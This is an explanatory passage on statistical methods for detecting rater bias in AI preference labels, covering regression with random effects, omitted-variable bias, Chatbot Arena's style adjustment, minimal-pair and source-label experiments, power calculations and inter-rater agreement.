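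A simpler way to handle repeated raters is to compute one figure per person and test those figures. In the example, the auditor would test 40 win rates against 50%, which gives p ≈ 0.006. Mannering and colleagues similarly had 47 participants each rank 20 sets of faces, then averaged the attractiveness differences within each participant before testing. Averaging this way accounts for repeated raters but not for repeated images. Their participants shared five collections of faces, so a few unusual faces could affect many participants' averages at once.

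The auditor also has to correct for the number of impressions tested. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the next with 0.05 / 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, even when the impressions are correlated. It is never stricter than the Bonferroni correction, which would use 0.0025 for all 20 tests.

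If trust has the smallest p-value of the 20, it misses the first threshold, since 0.004 is greater than 0.0025. If the auditor had named only ten impressions in advance, the first threshold would have been 0.005 and trust would have passed. An auditor who tests 20 and reports ten would also appear to pass, but the threshold would not account for the ten unreported tests, so the list has to exist before the analysis. Missing the threshold does not show that trust has no effect, because the confidence interval still includes a win rate of 60%. The sensible next step is to collect more data from new raters, with trust as the only planned test.

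### A regression on the differences

Few existing datasets contain 2,000 pairs matched on quality. A regression lets the auditor use pairs that differ in quality, by estimating the effects of several differences at once. For chatbot answers it could take this form:

log-odds of choosing A = a + b₁ × (trust difference) + b₂ × (quality difference) + b₃ × (length difference) + b₄ × (format difference) + rater terms + item term

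This extends the Bradley–Terry model as the earlier definition of bias does, but with measured scores in place of the unknown q and z. The auditor fits the coefficients by minimising the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train a reward model. The values below are invented. Trust and quality are on seven-point scales, and A is the answer on the left of the screen.

| Term | Value | Meaning |
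|---|---|---|
| Constant (a) | 0.08 | If the answers match in every way, raters choose the left one 52% of the time |
| Trust (b₁) | 0.20 | An answer that seems one point more trustworthy, and is otherwise equal, wins 55% |
| Quality (b₂) | 0.80 | An answer one point better, and otherwise equal, wins 69% |
| Length (b₃) | 0.50 | An answer three times as long, and otherwise equal, wins 56% |
| Format (b₄) | 0.15 | If only one answer contains a list, and they are otherwise equal, it wins 54% |
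| Spread of raters' side habits | 0.30 | Standard deviation of individual raters' constants around 0.08 |
| Spread of raters' trust effects | 0.25 | Standard deviation of individual raters' trust coefficients around 0.20 |
| Spread between items | 0.40 | Standard deviation of whatever else makes raters agree on a particular pair |

The percentages for trust, quality, length and format exclude the small advantage of the left side. Length here is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths, so an answer three times as long as the other scores 0.5. For images, features such as resolution and cropping would replace length and lists.

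Under these coefficients, one point of apparent trustworthiness adds as much to an answer's log-odds of winning as a quarter of a point of quality (0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25). If answer A seems one point more trustworthy than answer B but is half a point worse in quality, its log-odds of winning are 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, so it wins about 45% of the time.

The last three rows describe random effects. The model treats individual raters as varying around the average in a bell curve and estimates the curve's width, rather than a separate fixed coefficient for every rater. The spread in trust effects accounts for the similarity between ratings from the same rater, as the design effect did in the simple count. With an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about a fifth of raters would favour the answer that seems less trustworthy. If the auditor leaves this term out and allows raters to differ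 only in their habit of clicking left or right, the confidence interval for the average trust effect will still be too narrow.

An item is a pair of outputs, and its term captures whatever leads raters to choose the same output, apart from the listed features. The auditor can estimate this term only if several raters judged the same pair. In the portrait example, each pair received one judgement, so the auditor can't tell whether a choice reflects something peculiar to the pair or a whim of the rater. If the same output appears in many pairs, or many pairs share a prompt, the auditor can add a term for the output or the prompt instead.

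As in the face studies, the choice of controls changes what a coefficient means. The trust coefficient of 0.20 is estimated with length held constant, so it excludes any trust that comes from an answer being longer. The auditor should therefore also report the result without controlling for length and format.

### When quality is missing or badly measured

Many preference datasets contain no separate quality score. If outputs that seem more trustworthy also tend to be better, a regression that omits quality will include some of its effect in the estimated effect of seeming trustworthy. The size of this omitted-variable bias is easy to calculate in a linear model, which predicts the probability of winning directly.

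Suppose that each unit of trust truly adds 0.02, or two percentage points, to the chance of winning, and each unit of quality adds 0.10:

chance of winning = 0.5 + 0.02 × trust difference + 0.10 × quality difference

Suppose also that quality rises by 0.4 units, on average, for each unit of trust. When the auditor compares pairs one unit apart in trust, they also differ by an average of 0.4 units in quality. That quality difference adds 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the trust effect appears to be 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, three times its true size. If trust had no effect, it would still appear to add 0.04.

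The error can also hide a bias. For example, participants in McGuire and colleagues' study trusted the less realistic diffusion faces more than the GAN faces. If realism is the target quality and falls by 0.4 units for each unit of trust, the same arithmetic gives 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, and the auditor would conclude that raters slightly dislike trustworthy faces. The formula is only approximate in a logistic regression, partly because leaving out any strong influence on the choice shrinks the other coefficients towards zero.

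Adding a quality score to the regression solves the problem only if the score is accurate. If the score contains random error, two outputs with the same score can still differ in true quality, and the one that seems more trustworthy will tend to be better. The trust coefficient picks up this remaining difference. The table continues the example, assuming that trust and quality differences each have a standard deviation of one and that errors in the quality score are unrelated to trust. Its reliabilities are based on Re Depaolini and Hasson's quality ratings, where 25 raters gave a reliability of 0.76.

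| Control for quality | Reliability | Apparent effect of trust (true effect 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.060 |
| Average of 3 raters | 0.28 | 0.050 |
| Average of 10 raters | 0.56 | 0.039 |
| Average of 25 raters | 0.76 | 0.031 |
| Perfect measure | 1.00 | 0.020 |

Controlling for quality with three raters per output removes only a quarter of the error, and even 25 raters leave more than a quarter of it in place. The control may work less well in a real dataset, because two outputs from one prompt are often close in quality, and noise can easily hide a small true difference. Collecting more quality ratings per output reduces the error, but collecting more pairs does not. If trust truly had no effect, the 25-rater control would still leave a false effect of 0.011, which would be highly significant in a large enough dataset. An auditor who knows the reliability of the quality ratings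 can also correct the estimate for it and show how the result changes over a plausible range of reliability values.

Using people to score quality creates a different risk, since they may be subject to the same halo effect as the original raters. Suppose their quality scores are free of random error but rise by 0.2 units for every unit of apparent trustworthiness, beyond any true difference in quality. The regression then subtracts 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 from the estimated trust effect, which reduces it to zero even though the labels are still biased. Where possible, the auditor should measure quality in a way that impressions cannot easily influence, such as checking each factual claim in an answer.

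### Partial correlation and LASSO

A partial correlation measures how closely two things move together after removing what a third thing explains about each. To get the partial correlation between trust and winning, the auditor predicts the trust difference from the quality difference, predicts the outcome from the quality difference in the same way, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it:

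r(T, W | Q) = (r_TW − r_TQ × r_WQ) / √((1 − r_TQ²)(1 − r_WQ²))

T stands for trust, W for winning and Q for quality. If the correlation is 0.30 between trust and winning, 0.50 between quality and winning, and 0.60 between trust and quality, the numerator is 0.30 − (0.60 × 0.50) = 0. Trust then has no linear relationship with winning after controlling for quality.

Re Depaolini and Hasson used this method to find out what image models learn from authenticity ratings. To each of six neural networks already trained on other image tasks, they added a small trainable component that predicted how authentic people would find an image. They trained each network ten times, and its predictions correlated with human ratings of new images at an average of 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the network. Authenticity and quality ratings were so closely related that a network could have reached these correlations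 by predicting quality.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Correlation with authenticity after removing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The two VGG networks learned almost nothing about authenticity beyond its overlap with quality. Although the researchers trained them on authenticity ratings, their predictions were closer to the quality ratings. EfficientNetB3's predictions had a lower raw correlation with authenticity than either VGG network's, but the correlation was still 0.20 after adjusting for quality, which a ranking by raw correlation would not show.

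These networks predicted average ratings, not which of two images a rater would prefer, so the figures don't measure the size of any bias in preference labels. The same method can be applied to preference labels, but it has the same weaknesses there. The quality ratings had a reliability of 0.76, so controlling for them did not fully control for quality. If shared rater error raised the correlation between quality and authenticity, the adjustment may also have removed some real information about authenticity. The remaining correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 could therefore be too high or too low. A partial correlation can suggest that trust and winning are related beyond quality, but it has no units, so the auditor needs the regression to estimate how many percentage points the chance of winning changes with each unit of trust.

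Sometimes an auditor has dozens of attributes and no good reason to prefer any of them. LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, can rank them. It chooses coefficients β to minimise:

prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … )

The penalty λ increases the loss for every non-zero coefficient. As the auditor raises λ, the coefficients shrink to exactly zero one after another, and the attributes whose coefficients stay non-zero longest rank highest. The auditor first needs to put all attributes on a common scale, or the ranking would depend on their units. For preference labels, the auditor would use within-pair attribute differences as predictors and cross-entropy as the prediction error. Mannering and colleagues applied LASSO to the scores of a reward model, HPSv3, and found that attractiveness ranked above 39 other face attributes.

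First place in such a ranking reflects only an attribute's simple correlation with the outcome. When λ is high enough that only one attribute remains, it is the one with the strongest such correlation, with no adjustment for the other 39. Only the lower ranks are adjusted for overlap with higher-ranked attributes. If two attributes are closely related, LASSO may keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample could reverse that choice.

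Measurement error can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose raters respond only to smooth skin, which would correlate 0.30 with winning if measured perfectly. If the skin scores have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.30 × √0.5, or 0.21. Suppose also that attractiveness has a true correlation of 0.8 with smooth skin and is scored with a reliability of 0.9. Its observed correlation with winning would be 0.30 × 0.8 × √0.9, or 0.23, so attractiveness would rank first even though it doesn't affect anyone's choice.

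Repeating the ranking on many random resamples of the data shows how stable it is. The auditor should also rank the attributes on one half of the dataset and test the top ones on the other half, because an attribute that LASSO picked for fitting the data well will look significant in that same data.

### How chatbot leaderboards adjust for style

The largest public use of this kind of regression is ranking chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for one. The site ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each chatbot a strength score. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published an adjustment for writing style in August 2024.

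Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the change. They add style differences to the regression alongside the models' strengths:

log-odds that the left answer wins = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β terms are the strengths of the two models. The z terms are the differences between their answers in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, and the γ for each feature measures how much raters favour it. Li and colleagues divide each length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

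Suppose, for example, that model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a difference of 0.41 in log-odds, and that its answers are longer by 0.25 on the length scale. If the length coefficient is 1.0, length accounts for 0.25 of the difference in log-odds. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54% between answers of equal length. In the 2024 data, several models changed places after the adjustment, mostly because of length.

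An auditor wants the style coefficients rather than the style-adjusted model strengths that a leaderboard operator wants. The leaderboard regression controls for quality less well than the one described above, because it has no quality score for each answer, only one strength per model, which covers that model's average quality. When a model gives a longer answer than usual and wins, the answer may also be better than usual. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient would include part of that improvement, and adjusting for length could then penalise a model for useful detail. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and say they hope to run randomised trials.

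LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to cover the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena notes that this version has the same limitation, because positive answers may also be better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length and formatting, and also for loading time, since people may prefer an answer simply because it appears sooner.

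Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that on 12 May 2026 Arena added two bias terms to the regression for its text, vision, search and document rankings. Arena had begun turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. The changelog lists no further terms up to 26 October 2026.

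Outsiders can check some of this work because, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the ranking code and part of the voting data are public. A blogger writing as ascl1u used 140,000 of the published votes to compare winning and losing answers on 11 text features. These adjustments are easy to make because software can count or classify everything they cover. An auditor testing whether voters favour answers that merely seem expert would still have to collect human scores of how expert each answer seems.

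### Why these results do not establish a cause

All of these tests measure association. Suppose that better lighting makes a portrait look both more trustworthy and more convincing as an image, and that the auditor's fidelity score ignores lighting. Apparent trustworthiness would then predict which portrait wins even if no rater responded to it. If the better-lit image wins 65% of the time and also looks more trustworthy in 70% of pairs, lighting alone would give the more trustworthy-looking image a win rate of 0.70 × 65% + 0.30 × 35% = 56%, which accounts for the entire observed effect. This calculation cannot rule lighting out, but it shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result, and the auditor may be able to judge whether 70% is plausible by looking at a sample of pairs.

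Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs that associations in ordinary data can overstate or understate how much a feature affects people's choices. They counted features in the training data, and also had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time and asked people to choose between versions. List formatting was more strongly related to people's choices in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, while jargon was less strongly related. The researchers suggest that features stand out more when they vary alone than when they are mixed with others, as in ordinary answers. The questions and participants also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison does not establish why the results differed.

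How a dataset was assembled can also create or hide an association. If a developer discarded outputs that were both poor and untrustworthy-looking, the untrustworthy-looking outputs that remain will be unusually good. Quality will seem to fall as outputs look more trustworthy, and a count of wins will understate any bias towards trustworthy-looking outputs. The auditor should find out how the developer selected the pairs, including what happened to ties and skipped comparisons.

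A test that finds no association can also miss a bias that varies by topic. Raters may favour confident answers to medical questions and dislike them in creative writing, and the two effects could cancel out. Testing each topic separately would reveal this, but the Holm correction would then have to cover more tests. A researcher who wants to know whether an impression changes raters' choices has to change the impression while keeping quality the same. The tests on existing labels help to decide which impressions are worth studying this way.

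## Experiments that separate bias from real quality

There are three common ways to vary an impression while keeping quality the same, and the choice between them depends on the impression.

| Design | What raters judge | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched outputs | Different outputs of equal quality that differ in the impression | The impression is hard to edit cleanly, such as how attractive a face seems |
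| Minimal pairs | Two versions of one output that differ in a single feature | The feature is easy to change, such as an answer's formatting or tone |
| Random source labels | The same outputs, labelled at random as human-made or AI-made | The auditor wants to know whether beliefs about the source affect ratings |

### Matched outputs: the face-ranking study

The user study by Mannering and colleagues is a good model for using matched outputs. It tested whether people rank attractive faces higher even when asked about image fidelity. The researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific, a paid research platform, and excluded four who withdrew consent or didn't finish the survey. The remaining 47 each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some read the instruction "Please rank these AI generated images in terms of image fidelity/quality", while the others ranked by aesthetic preference. Participants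 then rated the faces from 0 to 100 for trustworthiness, familiarity and attractiveness.

The instruction was false for half of the images. In each set, two faces came from a diffusion model and two were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a public collection of celebrity portraits. The researchers' ethics board approved the deception. Participants learned about it at the end and could withdraw their answers.

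The main analysis uses only the two photographs in each set. The researchers assumed that all the photographs had comparable fidelity, whereas a generated face might rank low because of a visible flaw, such as a misshapen iris. For each set, they subtracted the participant's attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one. If a participant ranked photograph A above photograph B and rated them 70 and 55, the difference is +15. Because each participant contributed 20 differences, the researchers averaged them into one number per participant, which left 47 observations instead of 940.

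If attractiveness had nothing to do with ranking, these averages would be equally likely to fall above or below zero. The researchers tested this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Suppose eight participants have averages of +12, +9, +7, +5, +4, −3, +2 and −1. The test ranks them by size, ignoring the sign, from 1 for the smallest to 8 for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here −1 has rank 1 and −3 has rank 3, for a total of 4. Eight participants can produce 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, all equally likely if attractiveness is irrelevant. Only 7 of these have a negative total of 4 or less, so p = 7/256, or 0.027. Because the test uses ranks, one participant with extreme ratings cannot dominate the result.

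Mannering and colleagues used a one-sided test, so only a preference for attractive faces could count as a positive result. They found this preference under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic preference instruction (p = 0.0006). Both results remain significant after the Holm correction.

A one-sided Mann–Whitney U test compared the two instructions. It pairs every participant in the aesthetic group with every participant in the other group and counts how often the first has the larger average difference. If the instruction had no effect, that would happen in about half the pairs. The result was p = 0.028, so the aesthetic instruction seems to have produced the stronger preference for attractive faces. The paper does not give the group sizes, but for groups of 23 and 24, this p-value means that the aesthetic participant had the larger difference in about 66% of the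 pairs.

Photographs that participants found more trustworthy also tended to rank higher, but the evidence was weaker than for attractiveness. Familiarity had no significant relationship with rank, and neither result differed significantly between the two instructions. Mannering and colleagues give no figures for trustworthiness or familiarity. If people tend to trust faces they find attractive, the trust result could reflect the same attractiveness bias, so a follow-up study should analyse the two ratings together. Mannering and colleagues also don't report how often the more attractive photograph won. We can tell from the p-values that participants favoured attractive faces, but not how many preference labels this bias would change.

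### Other explanations for the face result

Participants ranked the faces before rating them, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings, and a small shift would be enough to create a false result. Suppose attractiveness has no effect on ranking, and one person's ratings of two random photographs differ with a standard deviation of 30 points. If 23 participants judge 20 sets each, the average difference has a standard error of 30 / √(20 × 23), or 1.4 points. If participants then raise their rating of the higher-ranked photograph by two points and lower the other by two, the four-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.002, close to the actual result for fidelity. The shift could be larger after an aesthetic ranking, since aesthetic preference is more closely related to attractiveness, and this might explain the difference between the instructions.

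Having different people rate attractiveness would remove this problem. To measure each rater's own impression instead, the researcher can collect the attractiveness ratings in a separate session, randomly assign half of the raters to do that session first, and compare the two halves to see whether the order matters. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues that randomised the order of two similar tasks. Its 65 participants rated the attractiveness of 60 images and sorted them into computer-generated and human-made, and the order made no difference. But an experiment of that size could miss a small shift, and the participants were not ranking images by quality.

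The photographs may also have differed in fidelity. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), which describes how CelebA-HQ was made, reports that the originals ranged from 43 × 55 to 6,732 × 8,984 pixels. The researchers who built the collection used one neural network to remove compression artefacts and another to increase the resolution fourfold, so software may have added some of the detail. If the more attractive celebrities tended to have better originals, participants could have ranked purely by fidelity and still appeared to favour attractive faces.

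Mannering and colleagues offer two checks on fidelity. None of the photographs they used carries the dataset's "blurry" label, but that label applies to only 0.38% of the dataset's images and would miss any smaller difference in sharpness. In 87 of the 100 sets, an AI-image detector gave the generated faces a higher average probability of being fake than the photographs, but the main analysis compares photographs with each other, not with generated faces.

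A better approach is to have other people score each photograph's fidelity, then pair photographs with nearly equal scores. Attractiveness could influence these scores too, so the researcher could show the scorers only small crops of hair, skin or background. The researcher could also start with photographs of more uniform quality, as Makowski and colleagues did by taking theirs from a research database.

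The sample was also small, particularly for comparing the two instructions. The p-value of 0.028 would be about 0.056 in a two-sided test, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants who took longer over the survey tended to show less attractiveness bias, but that relationship was not significant. A repeat should recruit more people, draw their sets from a larger pool of faces, and publish the planned tests before collecting data.

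Even with these changes, matched outputs can rule out only quality as an explanation. Attractive faces may also look younger, happier or better groomed, and raters could be responding to any of these. To isolate the effect of attractiveness, the researcher has to change how attractive the same face looks.

### Minimal pairs and how edits go wrong

A minimal pair is two versions of one output that differ in a single feature. For example, one version might list the benefits of exercise in a sentence and the other in numbered points. If raters consistently choose the numbered version, the formatting is the likely cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 such pairs for each of five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority verdict counted.

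An edit can easily change more than the researcher intended, especially if a language model does the editing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with film reviews scored by a reward model. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change whether each review started with a vowel and nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote a review so that it no longer started with a vowel. A researcher comparing the two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, when the typos were probably responsible.

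Their solution is to rewrite the output twice. The language model changes the feature, then changes it back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites instead of using the original. In the example, the second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs the same way.

Rewriting twice works only if the unintended changes are the same in both directions. Reber and colleagues also assume that these changes add a fixed amount to the score, whether or not the feature is present. Rewriting medical answers to change their confidence could break the first assumption. A language model asked to make an answer more confident might delete a correct warning about side effects. If it is then asked to make the answer less confident, it might add a vague "results may vary" instead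 of restoring the warning. The two rewrites would then differ in medical content as well as tone. Reber and colleagues validated the method on automated scorers, so a researcher using it with human raters should also check the pairs in other ways.

One useful check is to ask some raters to compare the original response with a version in which the feature was changed and then restored. The feature should be the same in both, so a consistent preference for either one shows that the editing changed something else. An even split is reassuring but not conclusive, because two unintended changes could cancel out.

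People who have not seen the pairs should also rate the target quality of each version by itself. The two versions need very similar average ratings. If one point of quality adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning, as in the earlier regression example, a difference of only 0.15 points would make the better version win 53% of the time. Estimating the average difference to within 0.1 points would take about 1,100 ratings of each version type, assuming independent ratings with a standard deviation of 1.2. A nonsignificant difference in a test with 50 ratings is therefore weak evidence that the edit preserved quality. For factual answers, checking whether both versions make the same claims takes less work.

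Editing an image can also make it look worse, whatever the edit changes. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real photographs in several steps and scored the results with four automated image scorers. Two of them, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, gave lower scores to edits in both directions. As a placebo, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, and the scores fell by about as much. The lower scores from these two scorers were therefore mainly due to the editing, not to skin tone. If Xu had only lightened the skin, the drop in score would have looked like a preference for darker skin.

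When Xu repeated the experiment on generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin, whereas on real photographs it slightly favoured lighter skin. A researcher should therefore edit the kind of image the audit is about, apply the edit in both directions and at several strengths, and include a placebo edit. Some features may be impossible to edit cleanly. Xu tried to change body shape by stretching or narrowing the torso, but could not separate the effect of body shape from that of the resulting distortion. These results come from software, and human raters might notice different flaws.

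Attractiveness is also difficult to edit in isolation. Mannering and colleagues edited it in one of their tests of reward models and say they cannot guarantee that nothing else changed. A researcher could edit each face in several different ways, such as changing its proportions in one version and its hairstyle in another. If all the edits raise attractiveness and all the edited versions win more often, a side effect of any single edit is a less likely explanation.

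Raters who see two nearly identical outputs may also guess the experiment's purpose. The researcher can hide it by mixing in ordinary pairs, or by never showing the two versions together. In the second design, half of the raters compare version A with a third output, C, and the other half compare version B with C. The difference between A's and B's win rates against C measures the effect of the edit.

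### Random source labels

The simplest way to keep quality constant is to leave the output unchanged and vary only what raters believe about it. The researcher shows everyone the same outputs, each randomly labeled "human" or "AI". Any consistent difference in ratings must then come from the labels. This design suits perceived authenticity, which is hard to change by editing the output without also affecting quality.

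Haverals and Martin used it in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), in a task similar to collecting preference labels. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one short story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Their 556 participants each compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw no authorship labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels reversed. Each participant was in only one group because someone who saw both correct and reversed labels could have worked out the study's purpose.

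Participants chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with reversed labels. A simple model separates the effect of the labels from that of the text. Let t be the advantage of the AI passages in log-odds, and m the advantage of carrying the human label instead of the AI label:

correct labels: t − m = ln(0.478 / 0.522) = −0.09

reversed labels: t + m = ln(0.615 / 0.385) = 0.47

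Solving these gives t = 0.19 and m = 0.28. The model predicts that participants would choose the AI passage 54.7% of the time when there are no labels, close to the actual 55.3%. Between two equally good passages, participants would choose the one labelled human about 57% of the time.

Some of this advantage may come from Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him and the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment using only AI models as judges, with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and found a similar bias. An auditor should use neutral labels with human raters, unless the audit is about authors' names.

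Researchers can also vary the labels when people rate outputs one at a time. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice written by humans and by AI, with both kinds labelled sometimes as human and sometimes as AI. Advice labelled human averaged 3.91 for overall quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled AI. But AI-written advice scored higher than human-written advice on cognitive empathy, meaning how well it showed an understanding of the other person (4.17 against 3.50). If each text had carried only its true label, the advantage of the AI text and the penalty for the AI label would have partly cancelled out.

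Authorship labels do not always have a detectable effect. *Know Your Author* (2026), a short-story experiment that had a published analysis plan, found no significant differences. Average ratings were 4.72 for stories labelled human, 4.52 for those labelled AI and 4.37 for those without a label. Assuming roughly 85 readers per group, an estimate based on the reported statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in ratings between the human and AI labels runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. The result is therefore compatible with no effect or with a gap as large as the one for advice.

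The low average for unlabelled stories could be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat missing labels as neutral. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), a study of how people judge flawed arguments, participants ranked comments without a stated source as their least favourite. Some readers may assume that someone left the label off to hide something. An auditor should therefore base the main test on the difference between the human and AI labels, and use an unlabelled group only as an extra comparison.

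Raters also have to notice and believe the label. The researcher can ask about both at the end of the survey, then explain any false labels. The main analysis should keep all participants, because disbelief may depend on which label they saw, and dropping those who disbelieved it could bias the result.

A label experiment measures the effect of telling raters the source of an output. In an ordinary dataset, raters form their own suspicions about the source, and Chen and colleagues point out that label studies do not show how they do so. Suppose raters suspect that one output is human and the other is AI in 10% of pairs, and the suspicion has the same effect as the labels in Haverals and Martin's experiment. The output that seems human would win about 57% of those pairs, but the average win rate over the whole dataset would rise by only 0.7 percentage points. An auditor therefore needs to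 find out how often raters have such suspicions before estimating how much they bias the ratings.

### How many judgements an experiment needs

Before collecting data, the researcher should decide on the smallest bias that would matter and calculate how many judgements it takes to detect it. If equal quality should produce a 50% win rate and the bias raises it to p, the required number of independent judgements is approximately:

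n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the bias is real. For p = 0.53, the fraction is 1.96 / 0.0009, so the experiment needs about 2,180 judgements.

| True win rate of the favoured output | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,620 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
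| 53% | 2,180 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many judgements. By the same formula, the 100 majority verdicts that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected per feature give 80% power only if one version wins at least about 64% of them.

Most raters judge many pairs, so the researcher has to multiply the required number of judgements by the design effect. The next table shows the results for a 53% win rate and an intraclass correlation of 0.05.

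| Judgements per rater | Design effect | Total judgements | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 3,160 | 316 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 4,250 | 213 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 7,520 | 151 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 12,970 | 130 |

Going from 50 to 100 judgements per rater reduces the number of raters needed by only 21 but adds more than 5,000 judgements. At this correlation, no experiment with fewer than about 109 raters can reach 80% power, however many pairs each one judges. A pilot with a few dozen raters can give only a rough estimate of the correlation, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat higher value.

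Under the same assumptions, a study with 47 participants and 20 comparisons each has 80% power only for win rates of about 56% or more. Mannering and colleagues analysed the size of attractiveness differences, which carries more information than a count of wins, so their test may have been more sensitive. An auditor who wants to know how many labels a bias changes still needs the win rate, and therefore a larger sample.

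Comparing two groups takes even more data. If raters choose the more attractive of two equally good images 56% of the time under an aesthetic instruction and 53% under a fidelity instruction, detecting the difference takes about 4,300 independent judgements per instruction. A similar number is needed when separate groups see the two versions of a minimal pair, each compared with a third output. Detecting a three-point difference between the versions' win rates then takes about 8,700 judgements in total, four times as many as when raters see the two versions side by side.

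## Checking the raters and the conditions they worked under

An experiment can show that an impression sways raters in general, but the auditor also needs to know which raters it swayed in the actual dataset, how strongly, and whether the effect changed as they worked. To find out, the auditor needs a record of who made each label, when, for which vendor, under which version of the instructions, and which output appeared on the left. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps, include rater IDs less reliably, and usually omit what else a rater saw that day. An auditor should therefore ask the developer for these records before planning the checks.

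### Why agreement does not rule out bias

Developers often judge raters by how well they agree with each other. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two raters disagree about the same item, and D_e is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers among the items. An alpha of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

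Suppose three raters each see ten pairs of factual answers and have to pick the accurate answer in each pair, left (L) or right (R). All three pick the answer that sounds more confident.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R |
| More confident answer | L | R | L | R | L | R | R | L | R | L |
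| Choice of all three raters | L | R | L | R | L | R | R | L | R | L |

They agree on every pair, so alpha is 1.00, but each rater and the majority vote are right on only six of the ten. If three other raters judge accuracy and each makes two mistakes, never on the same pair and with the mistakes split evenly between left and right, each is right 80% of the time and their majority vote is right on all ten pairs. But these raters split two to one on six pairs, so D_o is 0.40, D_e is 0.52 and alpha is only 0.23, and a developer who kept the team with the higher alpha would keep the biased one.

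For numerical scores, auditors often use the intraclass correlation, which here means the share of variation in scores that lies between outputs. (The design effect uses the same statistic with judgements grouped by rater.) It can differ greatly from an ordinary correlation. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people scored outputs from eight systems, and their scores correlated at 0.17 to 0.18. The intraclass correlation and alpha were lower, at 0.116 and 0.014, mainly because the raters used the scale differently, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. These differences matter when different people score different outputs, but they mostly cancel out when the same person compares outputs.

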